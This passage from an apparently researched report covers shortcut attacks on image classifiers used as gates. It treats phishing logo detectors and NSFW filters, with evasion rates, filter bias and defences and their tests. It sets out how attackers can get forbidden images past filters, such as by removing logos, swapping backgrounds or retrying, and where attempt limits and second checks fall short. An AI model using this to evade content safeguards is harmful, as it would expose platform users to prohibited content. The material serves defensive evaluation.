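Many of the closely matching logos had similarity scores not far below the detector's threshold, and the researchers suggest that some attackers may have adjusted them to stay there. The scores are weak evidence of this, because any page missed at that stage has to score below the threshold, and a close copy would naturally score near it. The range of scores was also fairly wide for Phishpedia, where 190 of 206 such logos scored between 0.6 and the threshold of 0.83.

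### Visible and computed changes to logos

Ji and colleagues then created their own altered logos, starting from genuine pages of the 110 known brands. They made 13 kinds of visible change, such as different colours, lettering or positions, and also used five methods to compute small perturbations. PhishIntention and Phishpedia accept any page whose address belongs to the brand, so the fair comparison for them uses invented addresses that resemble the real ones.

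| Logo on the page | Detected by PhishIntention | Detected by Phishpedia |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 23.9% | 67.7% |
| Computed perturbation | 21.0% | 58.8% |
| Visible change, all 13 kinds | 18.6% | 53.0% |
| Removed | 0.8% | 11.4% |

Visible changes reduced detection more than computed perturbations on both detectors. Involution flagged 64.1 percent of pages with visible changes and 74.8 percent of those with perturbations. The result fits the argument that attackers have little reason to compute gradients, but the comparison favours visible changes because the researchers computed the perturbations against one model and tried them on others. An attacker with direct access to a detector could probably do better. The average for visible changes also depends on which kinds were included, since some had almost no effect, while removing the logo got pages past both detectors nearly every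 time.

The large effect of removing the logo does not show that the detectors had learned a shortcut. Their task is to find pages that imitate a brand at an address the brand does not own. A copied logo is real evidence of imitation, and the designers meant the detectors to use it. But a page can imitate a brand without its logo, so a detector that checks only for logos can miss such pages.

A better test for a shortcut is to show the detector a logo on a page that does not imitate the brand, much as Neuhaus and colleagues showed networks bird feeders without hummingbirds. *VisualPhishNet* (2019) reports such a test, using harmless pages that contained another website's logo. The detector matched only 3.07 percent of them to that website. It also recognised a phishing page without a logo from the rest of its design. A logo alone therefore does not seem to be enough for a match. Although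 VisualPhishNet uses more of the page than the logo, it caught only about 41 percent of the pages in the later evaluation.

PhishZoo is a clearer example of reliance on irrelevant features, though not visual ones. It picks keywords from a page's address and code to identify the brand, and Ji and colleagues found that words as common as "the" and "in" sometimes influenced its decisions. They did not report any attacker exploiting this.

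### Filters for unsafe images

Filters for unsafe images have to recognise a broad category, unlike phishing detectors, which compare a page with known brands. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) studied three "not safe for work" (NSFW) filters in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*. Researchers and developers had used these filters on datasets or generated images. One is a convolutional network. Another, the CLIP-classifier, adds a small trained network to CLIP. The third, CLIP-distance, compares CLIP's embedding of an image with 17 undisclosed concepts, and is the safety checker in a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

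The audit used more than 22,000 photographs of people from two public collections. The researchers treated all the photographs as safe, so every flagged picture counted as a false alarm. The CLIP-classifier flagged 834 of 11,106 pictures in the collection with more varied web images, and one of 11,685 in a control set of pictures without people.

All three filters flagged pictures of women more often than pictures of men, based on perceived gender. The CLIP-classifier flagged 18.5 percent of pictures of women and 0.7 percent of pictures of men in the web collection, and 5.1 and 0.8 percent in the other collection. For CLIP-distance, the gap was 1.4 points in one collection and almost zero in the other. All three filters also had higher rates for people with lighter skin, although the collections contained far fewer pictures of people with darker skin. Rates also varied with perceived age.

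These differences could partly reflect the pictures themselves, since web photographs of women may differ from those of men in clothing or pose. Leu and colleagues report, however, that most of the flagged women were doing ordinary things such as playing sports, eating or posing for a camera. Heatmaps of the regions that influenced the decisions also pointed to incidental features. The CLIP-classifier responded mainly to faces, especially women's. In one picture it focused on a woman's face even though a man beside her showed much more skin. The convolutional network responded to hands and to people eating, and CLIP-distance to some kinds of food.

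A face or a meal does not make a picture unsafe, so these features behave like shortcuts. The evidence is weaker than a controlled edit would provide, because the heatmaps cover selected errors and nobody changed one feature while keeping the rest of the picture fixed. The training images for two of the filters are also poorly documented, so it is hard to confirm where the associations came from.

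The audit did not measure missed violations because Leu and colleagues lacked a reliable set of labelled unsafe images and had ethical objections to collecting one. A feature that causes false alarms may also cause misses when it is absent, as the room does in the two-cue filter. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, found that changing harmless elements of a scene can make NSFW filters miss unsafe content.

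### Missing incident data

None of these studies identifies a real evader who exploited a particular shortcut in an image filter. Collections of supposedly real attacks are of limited help. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews such cases, mostly from a public catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE, and puts attacks that academics carried out without malice in a separate category. *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023), for example, tested whether Google Chrome's phishing detector could be evaded after Google had added an image classifier to it. Such tests can reveal a weakness in a deployed system, but not whether criminals use it.

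User reports provide examples of real attacks but have their own bias. In *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025) analysed messages that had passed every security layer at five companies over ten months. Recipients had recognised and reported each one, so messages that fooled both the filters and the recipients are missing. It is also impossible to tell from a message's success alone which of its features mattered, or whether an image classifier examined it at all.

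In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, a paper on detecting network intrusions, still cited Apruzzese and colleagues for the point that nobody had concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection. Investigators may have missed such attacks, since small perturbations are hard to see.

Operators are in a better position to collect the missing data. When a filter blocks an image and the same account later gets a similar one through, the operator can compare the two to see what the uploader changed. The operator could then undo one change at a time and record the score after each. If restoring the original background were enough to get the image blocked again, the background change would be responsible for the evasion. The operator could also check whether the original background was associated with the label in the training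 data. On a platform that uses several checks, such as Facebook, the operator would also have to record which check made each decision.

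## Defences and how to test them

When an operator finds that changing the background got an image past the classifier, an obvious response is to make the classifier ignore backgrounds. Most published defences attempt this during training, and they differ in how much extra information about the images they need. An operator can also leave the classifier unchanged and limit repeated attempts, add a second check or have people review images.

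### Worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy is a poor measure of these defences, because a shortcut works for most test images. Researchers therefore divide the images into groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut value. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (accuracy on g)

The usual benchmark is Waterbirds, with its pictures of birds pasted onto land or water. Its 4,795 training pictures are very unevenly divided:

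| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would get 95 percent of these pictures right, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero. For a gate, the most important group is forbidden content in a setting typical of allowed images, because that is what a shortcut attack produces.

Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with standard training. It classified 93.6 percent of the test pictures correctly, but only 74.9 percent in its worst group. When they removed the 240 birds in unusual habitats from the training data, overall accuracy fell to 68.4 percent and worst-group accuracy to 33.4 percent.

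### Randomised backgrounds

If every kind of object appears equally often on every kind of background in the training images, the background no longer predicts the label. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet-9 composites in which each object had the background of a randomly chosen class. On new composites with random backgrounds, this network was 17.3 points more accurate than a normally trained one. Its advantage was 22.3 points when the background always came from a class other than the object's. On backgrounds without objects it scored 15 percent, where guessing gives 11, so it had learned little from backgrounds.

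The gains came with lower accuracy on ordinary images. The two-cue filter has the same trade-off, since the room is useful evidence until enough violators replace it. The reported gains are averages over random or fixed kinds of mismatch, so a defence could do worse than that against an attacker who searches for the worst background.

When violators stop using a room, retraining makes that room a sign of an allowed image. Random backgrounds avoid this cycle. If the room is equally common in both classes, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the logarithm of that ratio is 0, so adding or removing the room doesn't change the score.

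Swapping backgrounds requires the outline of every object, which takes a lot of work to draw by hand. Roder and Schweighofer's method, AutoBackSwap, needs much less labelling and no labels for what the backgrounds show. For Waterbirds, people marked the squares of a 16-by-16 grid that contained the bird in 287 pictures. A detector trained on these labels then marked the birds in the remaining pictures. An image generator filled the hole left by each bird, and the training program pasted resized, shifted and rotated birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds.

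The detector mattered more than the generator. Filling the holes with each picture's average colour instead of the generator's output lowered worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points. But accuracy fell sharply when the detector's labels marked only squares that the bird covered completely, probably because parts of the bird then stayed in the background. Coarser grids also did worse. The method protects only against cues outside the object's outline, since a logo on the object moves with it and still predicts the class.

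### Training with group labels

Other defences keep the pictures as they are and use labels for the shortcut as well as the class. Ordinary training minimises the average loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, instead minimises the loss of the worst group:

minimise, over the network's weights, the maximum over groups g of (average loss on g)

The 56 waterbirds on land can then influence training as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land. *Last-layer retraining*, also called deep feature reweighting, refits only the final layer of a trained network, using equal numbers of images from each group. It needs fewer group labels and little computation, but it works only if the earlier layers already respond to the core features.

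Roder and Schweighofer compared both methods with their own. They also tested general augmentation that mixes and recolours images, and an earlier method by Chang, Adam and Goldenberg that uses object outlines to generate extra training pictures.

| Method | Extra information | Worst-group accuracy, all groups in training | Worst-group accuracy, usual habitats only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 33.4% |
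| General augmentation | None | 74.3% | 15.9% |
| Group DRO | Group labels | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | Group labels for a balanced set | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Chang and colleagues | Outlines of all objects | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | Grid labels for 287 pictures | Over 92.7% | 92.2% |

The two methods that use group labels did worse than ordinary training when no training picture showed a bird in an unusual habitat, because they had no rare examples to give more weight to. An operator may well lack such examples too, since they are the pictures an attacker would create.

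AutoBackSwap does not always help this much. On Spawrious, a set of generated dog pictures, it scored 88.9 percent in one of the easier tests, against 89.1 percent for ordinary training. In one of the harder tests, it raised worst-group accuracy from 51.3 to 64.3 percent.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows how much last-layer retraining depends on what the network has already learned. In one experiment, Alavi trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, to classify birds in pictures where two shortcuts, the background and a watermark, varied at random. Worst-group accuracy was 98.2 percent after retraining the whole network and 95.7 percent after retraining only the last layer.

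In another experiment, a smaller network learned from scratch to distinguish cats from dogs in pictures with four strong artificial cues, such as a coloured border. Retraining the whole network then gave 71.3 percent, while retraining the last layer gave only 19 percent. The cues were so useful that the network never learned to represent the animals properly.

### Suppressing known cues

A defence can also act on the evidence that a classifier takes from the background. Setpal and Liu divide the score into contributions from the regions of a picture. Let C_k(r) be the amount by which region r favours the correct class over class k. Ordinary cross-entropy loss can then be written as

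log Σ_k exp(−Σ_r C_k(r))

where any region that supports the correct class lowers the loss. Their version treats the object and its context differently:

log Σ_k exp(−Σ_object C_k(r) + Σ_context |C_k(r)|)

Because of the absolute value, a contribution from the context raises the loss whichever class it supports, so training pushes these contributions towards zero. The method needs object outlines only during training, and rough ones from an existing segmentation model are often enough. Setpal and Liu report consistent improvements on Waterbirds, Spawrious and two ImageNet-based tests, all with convolutional networks.

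SpuFix, a repair by Neuhaus and colleagues, works on a finished classifier and needs no retraining. After people have identified the set S_k of directions that correspond to spurious features of class k, the new score is

f_k(x) − Σ_(l in S_k) max(α_l(x), 0)

After the repair, a bird feeder can no longer raise the score for "hummingbird". The human work is the 13 hours of screening that found the features. To repair a different network, the method looks for the direction in that network that varies most closely with the original direction across the class's training images.

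On the network used to find the features, SpuFix raised the average AUC on Spurious ImageNet from 0.630 to 0.763, while ordinary accuracy fell from 57.4 to 56.8 percent. Some of the new errors were on pictures where the object was not visible, so the earlier correct answers had not come from seeing the object. On stronger networks, the gains were smaller and ordinary accuracy hardly changed. The AUC of VOLO-D5 rose from 0.882 to 0.907, and that of a ConvNeXt-L pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection rose from 0.910 to 0.913.

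The formula removes only positive contributions, so it can counter an attacker who adds a feature that points to an allowed class, such as the feeder that made bees look like hummingbirds. It does little against an attacker who removes a feature that points to the forbidden class, because that class's score still falls without the feature.

### When one shortcut replaces another

All these methods require the operator to know or suspect which cue is the problem. Real pictures contain several such cues, and Li and colleagues found that suppressing one can increase reliance on another. In their UrbanCars dataset, a network has to tell city cars from country cars. In the training pictures, the background matches the type of car 95 percent of the time, and so does an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Both cues are wrong in only 0.25 percent of pictures.

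The table shows how many points of accuracy a ResNet-50 lost when one or both cues were wrong.

| Training | Accuracy with the usual mix | Loss, wrong background | Loss, wrong object | Loss, both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.8% | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
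| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Group DRO with only background labels made the network much less sensitive to the background but more than twice as sensitive to the object. Worst-group accuracy would have hidden this, because the loss when both cues were wrong got smaller.

Guessing the groups instead of labelling them does not solve the problem. One such method, EIIL, infers them from the mistakes of a partly trained network. After one pass through the data, the network's answers matched the background 82.6 percent of the time, so EIIL mainly corrected for the background and lost 24.7 points on wrong objects. After two passes, the network relied more on the objects, and EIIL lost 6.8 points on wrong objects but 21.5 on wrong backgrounds.

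The Last Layer Ensemble in the table is Li and colleagues' own method. It trains a separate final layer for each known kind of change, plus a classifier that estimates which change a picture has undergone and weights the layers accordingly. It doesn't need a label for each picture, but the operator still has to list the kinds of shortcut in advance.

The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Adding a watermark raised "carton" accuracy by 30 points without training on pictures with altered textures or backgrounds, and by 36 points with it. The difference amounts to only three pictures.

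Alavi derived a simple rule for when the problem occurs. In a linear model with independent cues, the core feature and the remaining shortcuts each add their weight if they point to the correct label and subtract it if they point to the wrong one. The decision is correct if the total is above zero. The two-cue filter works in the same way, with weights of 2.20 for the outline and 2.94 for the room. Suppose it also uses a watermark that appears in 92 percent of prohibited images and 8 percent of allowed ones, which has a weight of 2.44. A prohibited image with a visible outline then gets these scores:

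| Attacker's change | Filter uses every cue | Filter ignores the room | Filter ignores the room and watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +7.58 | +4.64 | +2.20 |
| Room replaced | +1.70 | +4.64 | +2.20 |
| Watermark removed | +2.70 | −0.24 | +2.20 |
| Both | −3.18 | −0.24 | +2.20 |

Before the defence, an attacker had to change both the room and the watermark. Once the filter ignores the room, removing the watermark is enough, because the room no longer helps to offset the missing watermark. The worst score still improved, from −3.18 to −0.24. The operator could leave some shortcuts uncovered if the outline outweighed all of them combined. With a watermark weight of 1.73, for example, ignoring the room would be enough to block the image in all four cases.

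The rule also predicted most changes in deep networks. In Alavi's bird pictures, training the network to ignore the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5 to 93.4 percent, but lowered accuracy on pictures where only the watermark was misleading from 97.3 to 93.5 percent. In a cat-and-dog test with eight artificial cues, a defence that covered four of them lowered accuracy by an average of 42.4 points on pictures where only uncovered cues were misleading. An attacker who can switch cues therefore benefits from a defence that covers only some of them, particularly if the attacker could change only one cue to begin with.

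### Training against small perturbations

Adversarial training, a standard defence against imperceptible changes, can make shortcut attacks easier. Moayeri and colleagues explain why with a linear model that has weights θ. The worst perturbation of size ε increases the model's absolute error by

ε‖θ‖_q

where q depends on the norm that limits the attacker. If p = 2, then q = 2. A model that puts a weight of 1 on a core feature has a norm of 1. If it splits the weight equally between that feature and a closely correlated spurious one, the norm falls to √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. The attacker then has to spread a limited budget over both features, so training favours using both.

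If p = ∞, then q = 1, and the norm is 1 in both cases. The attacker can change both features by the full amount, so splitting the weight has no advantage. Using the spurious feature helps only if its values are on a larger scale, because a small weight is then enough and the attacker's fixed change matters less.

Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, ten trained against p = 2 perturbations and ten against p = ∞ perturbations. On ImageNet-9, the accuracy gap between images with backgrounds of the right class and those with backgrounds of a random class was larger than for ordinary networks in nine of the p = 2 networks and five of the p = ∞ networks. Changing the class of the background caused a relative accuracy loss of 9.7 percent in an ordinary ResNet-50 and 18.9 percent in one trained against large p = 2 perturbations. On Waterbirds, all the p = 2 networks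 and six of the p = ∞ networks had a larger accuracy gap between usual and unusual habitats than ordinary networks did.

Adversarial training also lowers ordinary accuracy, which could have explained some of these results, so the researchers compared accuracy on two other tests. Accuracy on blurred or noisy ImageNet pictures fell roughly in proportion to ordinary accuracy. Accuracy on household objects photographed in unusual positions and settings fell by more, as one would expect if the networks relied more on context.

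*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (January 2026) examines when the trade-off holds. It models one core and one spurious feature, varying how strongly they correlate in training and how easy each is to separate into two classes. When the correlation is strong and the spurious feature is easier to separate, perturbing the training data under either norm makes the classifier less reliable when the correlation no longer holds.

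The exceptions all involve p = ∞. If the correlation is moderate, small perturbations of this kind can reduce reliance on the spurious feature for a wide range of separabilities. They can also help when the correlation is strong, if the core feature is easier to separate than the spurious one. Experiments agreed with these predictions but used linear classifiers and artificial data, because separability is hard to measure in real images. Backgrounds are often easier to learn than objects, so an operator should expect the trade-off unless tests on the actual classifier show otherwise.

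### Testing against someone who adapts

A test with random changes measures how a gate copes with bad luck. An attacker keeps whichever change works, so the test should do so too. For n forbidden images x_i and a set T of changes available to the attacker, the worst-case detection rate is

(1/n) Σ_i min over t in T of B(t(x_i))

where B is 1 if the gate blocks the altered image and 0 if it lets it through. Suppose a gate blocks 90 percent of forbidden images on each of ten backgrounds, but misses a different tenth of them each time. The average detection rate is 90 percent and the worst-case rate is zero, because every image passes on one of the backgrounds. The search that found a successful background for 87.5 percent of ImageNet-9 objects was a test of this kind.

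The set T should include combinations of changes. Alavi found that when eight cues all supported the same answer, randomising one rarely changed the decision because the others outweighed it. A test that checked only whether the decision changed found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while measuring how far the score moved revealed all eight. The changes should also vary the object's size and position, since Fatima and colleagues report that existing defences help little in the worst-performing groups when these vary.

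Operators should keep some shortcuts out of training and use them only for testing. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, the usual evaluation confirms that a model avoids particular known shortcuts, not that it uses relevant features. An operator who trains a gate to ignore backgrounds and then tests it only on backgrounds will miss a growing dependence on logos.

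The forbidden content also has to still be in the image after the edit, or the test will count correct decisions as evasions. Automatic checks for this are unreliable. When Alavi trained a network to propose edits, the network learned to paint over the object, and CLIP still accepted 79 to 92 percent of those edits as valid.

Edits can also fail by leaving the type of background unchanged. Text-guided edits damaged the object in at most 0.3 percent of cases, but only 14 to 43 percent of the accepted edits changed the type of background. A gate can appear robust in such a test because the attack never took place. Testers should therefore check a sample of edits for both damaged objects and unchanged backgrounds.

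Bad edits do even more harm when an operator trains on them. Alavi replaced the bird with one of the other class in 5 percent of the training pictures and kept the old label. When the defence covered only the background, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4 to 63.4 percent. The linear model gives the largest tolerable share of such mistakes as

δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1)

Here p is how often the core feature agrees with the label, R is the total weight of the uncovered shortcuts, and σ(R) = 1/(1 + e^(−R)). With p = 0.9 and an uncovered watermark of weight 1.73, the limit is about 6 percent. With no uncovered shortcut, it is 50 percent. These figures assume both classes are equally common. Waterbirds made up only 21 percent of Alavi's pictures, and the limits that fitted the experiment were 3 percent with the background covered and 21 percent with both shortcuts covered, instead of the predicted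 10 and 50. Forbidden images are usually rare, so an operator's limit may be even lower.

A human audit can also correct the test results. If 9 percent of accepted edits change the decision and up to 10 percent of accepted edits are invalid, then valid edits change the decision at most 10 percent of the time (0.09/0.90), before allowing for sampling error. Alavi used this correction to derive a guaranteed upper limit on the error rate. In the bird experiment, the limit was about 8 to 9 percent, while the measured rate was below 2 percent. The guarantee covers single edits drawn at random from known types, so it does not apply to an attacker who picks the worst edit or combines several.

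### Repeated attempts

Even a low success rate can be enough for a persistent attacker. If each try succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − s)^n

With s = 0.05, 20 tries succeed at least once with a probability of 64 percent.

Real tries are not independent. Sending the same file to the same classifier normally gives the same answer, and some pictures are much easier to get through than others. Suppose each changed version has a 50 percent chance of passing for one picture in ten, and no chance for the rest. The average success rate is still 5 percent, but after 20 tries only about 10 percent of the pictures have passed.

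An attacker who sees which changes fail can choose the next one better, as Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers did when they tested words on a filter. Once a change works, the attacker can reuse it on other pictures or share it, and the first try with it may then succeed. A test should record how many tries each picture needs and report the share of pictures that pass within one, five and 20 tries. It should also include a tester who starts with a change that has worked before.

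How much a limit on attempts helps depends on the same facts. With independent tries and s = 0.05, stopping each person after three tries lowers the chance of success from 64 to 14 percent. In the example where only one picture in ten is vulnerable, the same limit lowers the share that passes from 10 to about 9 percent, because vulnerable pictures usually pass within three tries.

A limit on tries cannot count those made on a surrogate model, and a limit per account does not connect tries from different accounts. Counting similar versions of a blocked picture across accounts would catch more of the tries spread over several accounts. Limits also affect honest users, especially those whose ordinary pictures the filter repeatedly misreads. One NSFW filter that Leu and colleagues audited flagged pictures of women far more often than pictures of men. With such a filter, locking an account after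 three blocked uploads would shut out many people because of the filter's shortcut.

### A second check

A second classifier helps only if it catches what the first one misses:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose the first classifier misses 10 percent of forbidden images and the second misses 20 percent. If their errors are independent, 2 percent of forbidden images get past both. If both classifiers rely on the background, an image that gets past the first may have a 90 percent chance of getting past the second, which makes the combined miss rate 9 percent. An attacker who deliberately changes the background can raise that rate further.

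Networks with different designs often respond to the same triggers, such as the bird feeder, when they are trained on similar pictures. A better second check might look only at the object, read any text, or compare the upload with images the operator has already blocked. Roder and Schweighofer considered classifying only the cut-out object, but chose to change the training data instead. Cutting out objects would require a reliable detector and extra computation for every new image. It would also give the attacker another target, because an object that the detector misses never reaches the classifier.

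The operator can estimate the second probability in the formula by running the second check on images that have already evaded the first. The second check's miss rate on ordinary forbidden images can't replace this estimate. If either check can block an image, false alarms also add up. With independent false alarm rates of 1.5 and 2 percent, the pair would block about 3.5 percent of allowed images. Having a person review images on which the checks disagree would avoid some of these mistakes but add work.

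### Human review

A person can usually recognise content that a shortcut attack has left visible, but reviewers who see only blocked images never see a successful evasion. The phishing detector that sent only uncertain pages to analysts had a similar gap.

An image that passes the classifier goes straight to its audience. Viewers may report it, but those who wanted to see forbidden content have little reason to. When a gate checks a person's age from a photograph, there may be no viewers to report it.

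Reviewing a random sample of passed images covers this gap, but it is inefficient when violations are rare. In AWS's invented example, 9,805 of the 10,000 images pass, and five of those are unsafe. A reviewer checking 1,000 of the passed images at random would have only about a 42 percent chance of finding one or more of the five. The operator could improve the odds by also reviewing images that resemble ones the gate has blocked, that come from accounts with recent blocks, or whose scores change sharply when software replaces the background. The random sample is still necessary because targeted selection can miss an evasion the operator has not thought of.

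Reviewing an image before publication can prevent the evasion but delays the upload, while reviewing it afterwards can only shorten the time the image stays up.
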